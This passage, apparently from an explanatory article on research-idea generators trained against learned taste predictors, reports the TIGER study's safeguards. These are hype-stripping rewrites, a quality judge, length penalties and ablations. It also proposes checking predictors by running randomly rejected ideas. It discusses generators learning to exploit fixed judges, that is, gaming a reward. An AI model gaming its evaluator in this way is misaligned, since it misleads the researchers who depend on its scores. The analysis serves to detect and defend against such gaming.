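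The size of the improvement depends heavily on which model judges it. GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas as impactful, while GPT-5.1 rated only 19.9% that way. All the evaluators rated the trained generator above the original, but they were again language models reading descriptions.

### Rewriting ideas before scoring them

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds several defences into the reward. The system learns one researcher's taste at a time, using ratings of 2,000 ideas from each of two PhD students and three language models. A reward model predicts the researcher's rating, and an eight-billion-parameter generator is trained to produce ideas with higher predicted ratings.

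Before the reward model sees an idea, another language model rewrites it in plain and modest wording. The rewriter has to remove hype and unsupported certainty without adding or changing any scientific content. A generator then gains little by calling its idea revolutionary. A separate quality judge reads the original idea and scores it from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. The reward is

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{4 - s_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

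where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the predicted rating and $s_d$ are the five quality scores, for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Ideas lose points for faithfulness if they present expected results as findings, as the fake-face idea did. The judge must also cite passages from the idea to support each score. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and reaches its maximum of 2 at 4,000.

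Gu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and had GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models, compare the resulting ideas with those of the full system. Terra chose the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons with the version without the quality judge, 51 of 76 with the version without the taste score, and 45 of 76 with the version without rewriting. The last result is 59%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 70%, so the benefit of rewriting could be due to chance.

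Another comparison raises doubts about using such a score as a filter. The full system beat a single idea from the untrained generator in 60 of 76 comparisons, and it won just as often against the idea with the highest taste score out of eight from that generator. So there is no sign that picking the highest-scoring idea of eight was better than taking the first one.

These results measure which ideas people like, and a researcher can like an idea that fails. Gu and colleagues note that assessing the ideas' impact would require carrying out the studies, and that more testing is needed of whether the rewriter preserves content and whether the quality judge is reliable. The human evidence is also thin. Of the two students, one preferred the system's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30.

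For an outcome predictor, neutral rewriting would have the same limit as a paraphrase test, since it leaves fashionable components in place. The quality judge might score them lower, but it is also a fixed model, with weaknesses that the generator can learn to exploit. Another common safeguard is a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its original behaviour. Kale and colleagues used a small penalty, while Gu and colleagues set theirs to zero.

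### Running some of the rejected ideas

A more reliable defence is to keep checking the predictor against experiments on the ideas it is currently used to evaluate. The research group needs to run both the selected ideas and a random sample of the rejected ones, under the same conditions. Without the rejected ideas, the group can't tell whether the selected ideas succeed more often than the rejected ones would have. It also can't tell whether a rise in failures means that the predictor has become worse or that the research goals have become harder.

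In the earlier example, suppose that the group generates 100 ideas in each of 30 rounds, and each time runs the top idea and one random rejected idea for the same goal. The chosen idea should win about 98% of these comparisons while the cue has its original spread, and about 76% once the cue varies five times as much. If the group investigates whenever the chosen ideas lose four or more of the 30 comparisons, it would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time and catch the change about 95% of the time, without having to know what the cue was.

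Milder drift is harder to detect. If the cue varied only twice as much, the chosen ideas would still win about 93% of the time, and the same rule would detect the change less than one time in five. Noise in the experiments would make detection even harder.

The 60 experiments would require more than 6,000 hours of work if each took as long as those in Si and colleagues' study. The check is much more practical where AI agents can run the experiments. The results would also be useful training data, because they would give the predictor labelled pairs from the generator it has to judge, including ideas it would otherwise have discarded untested.
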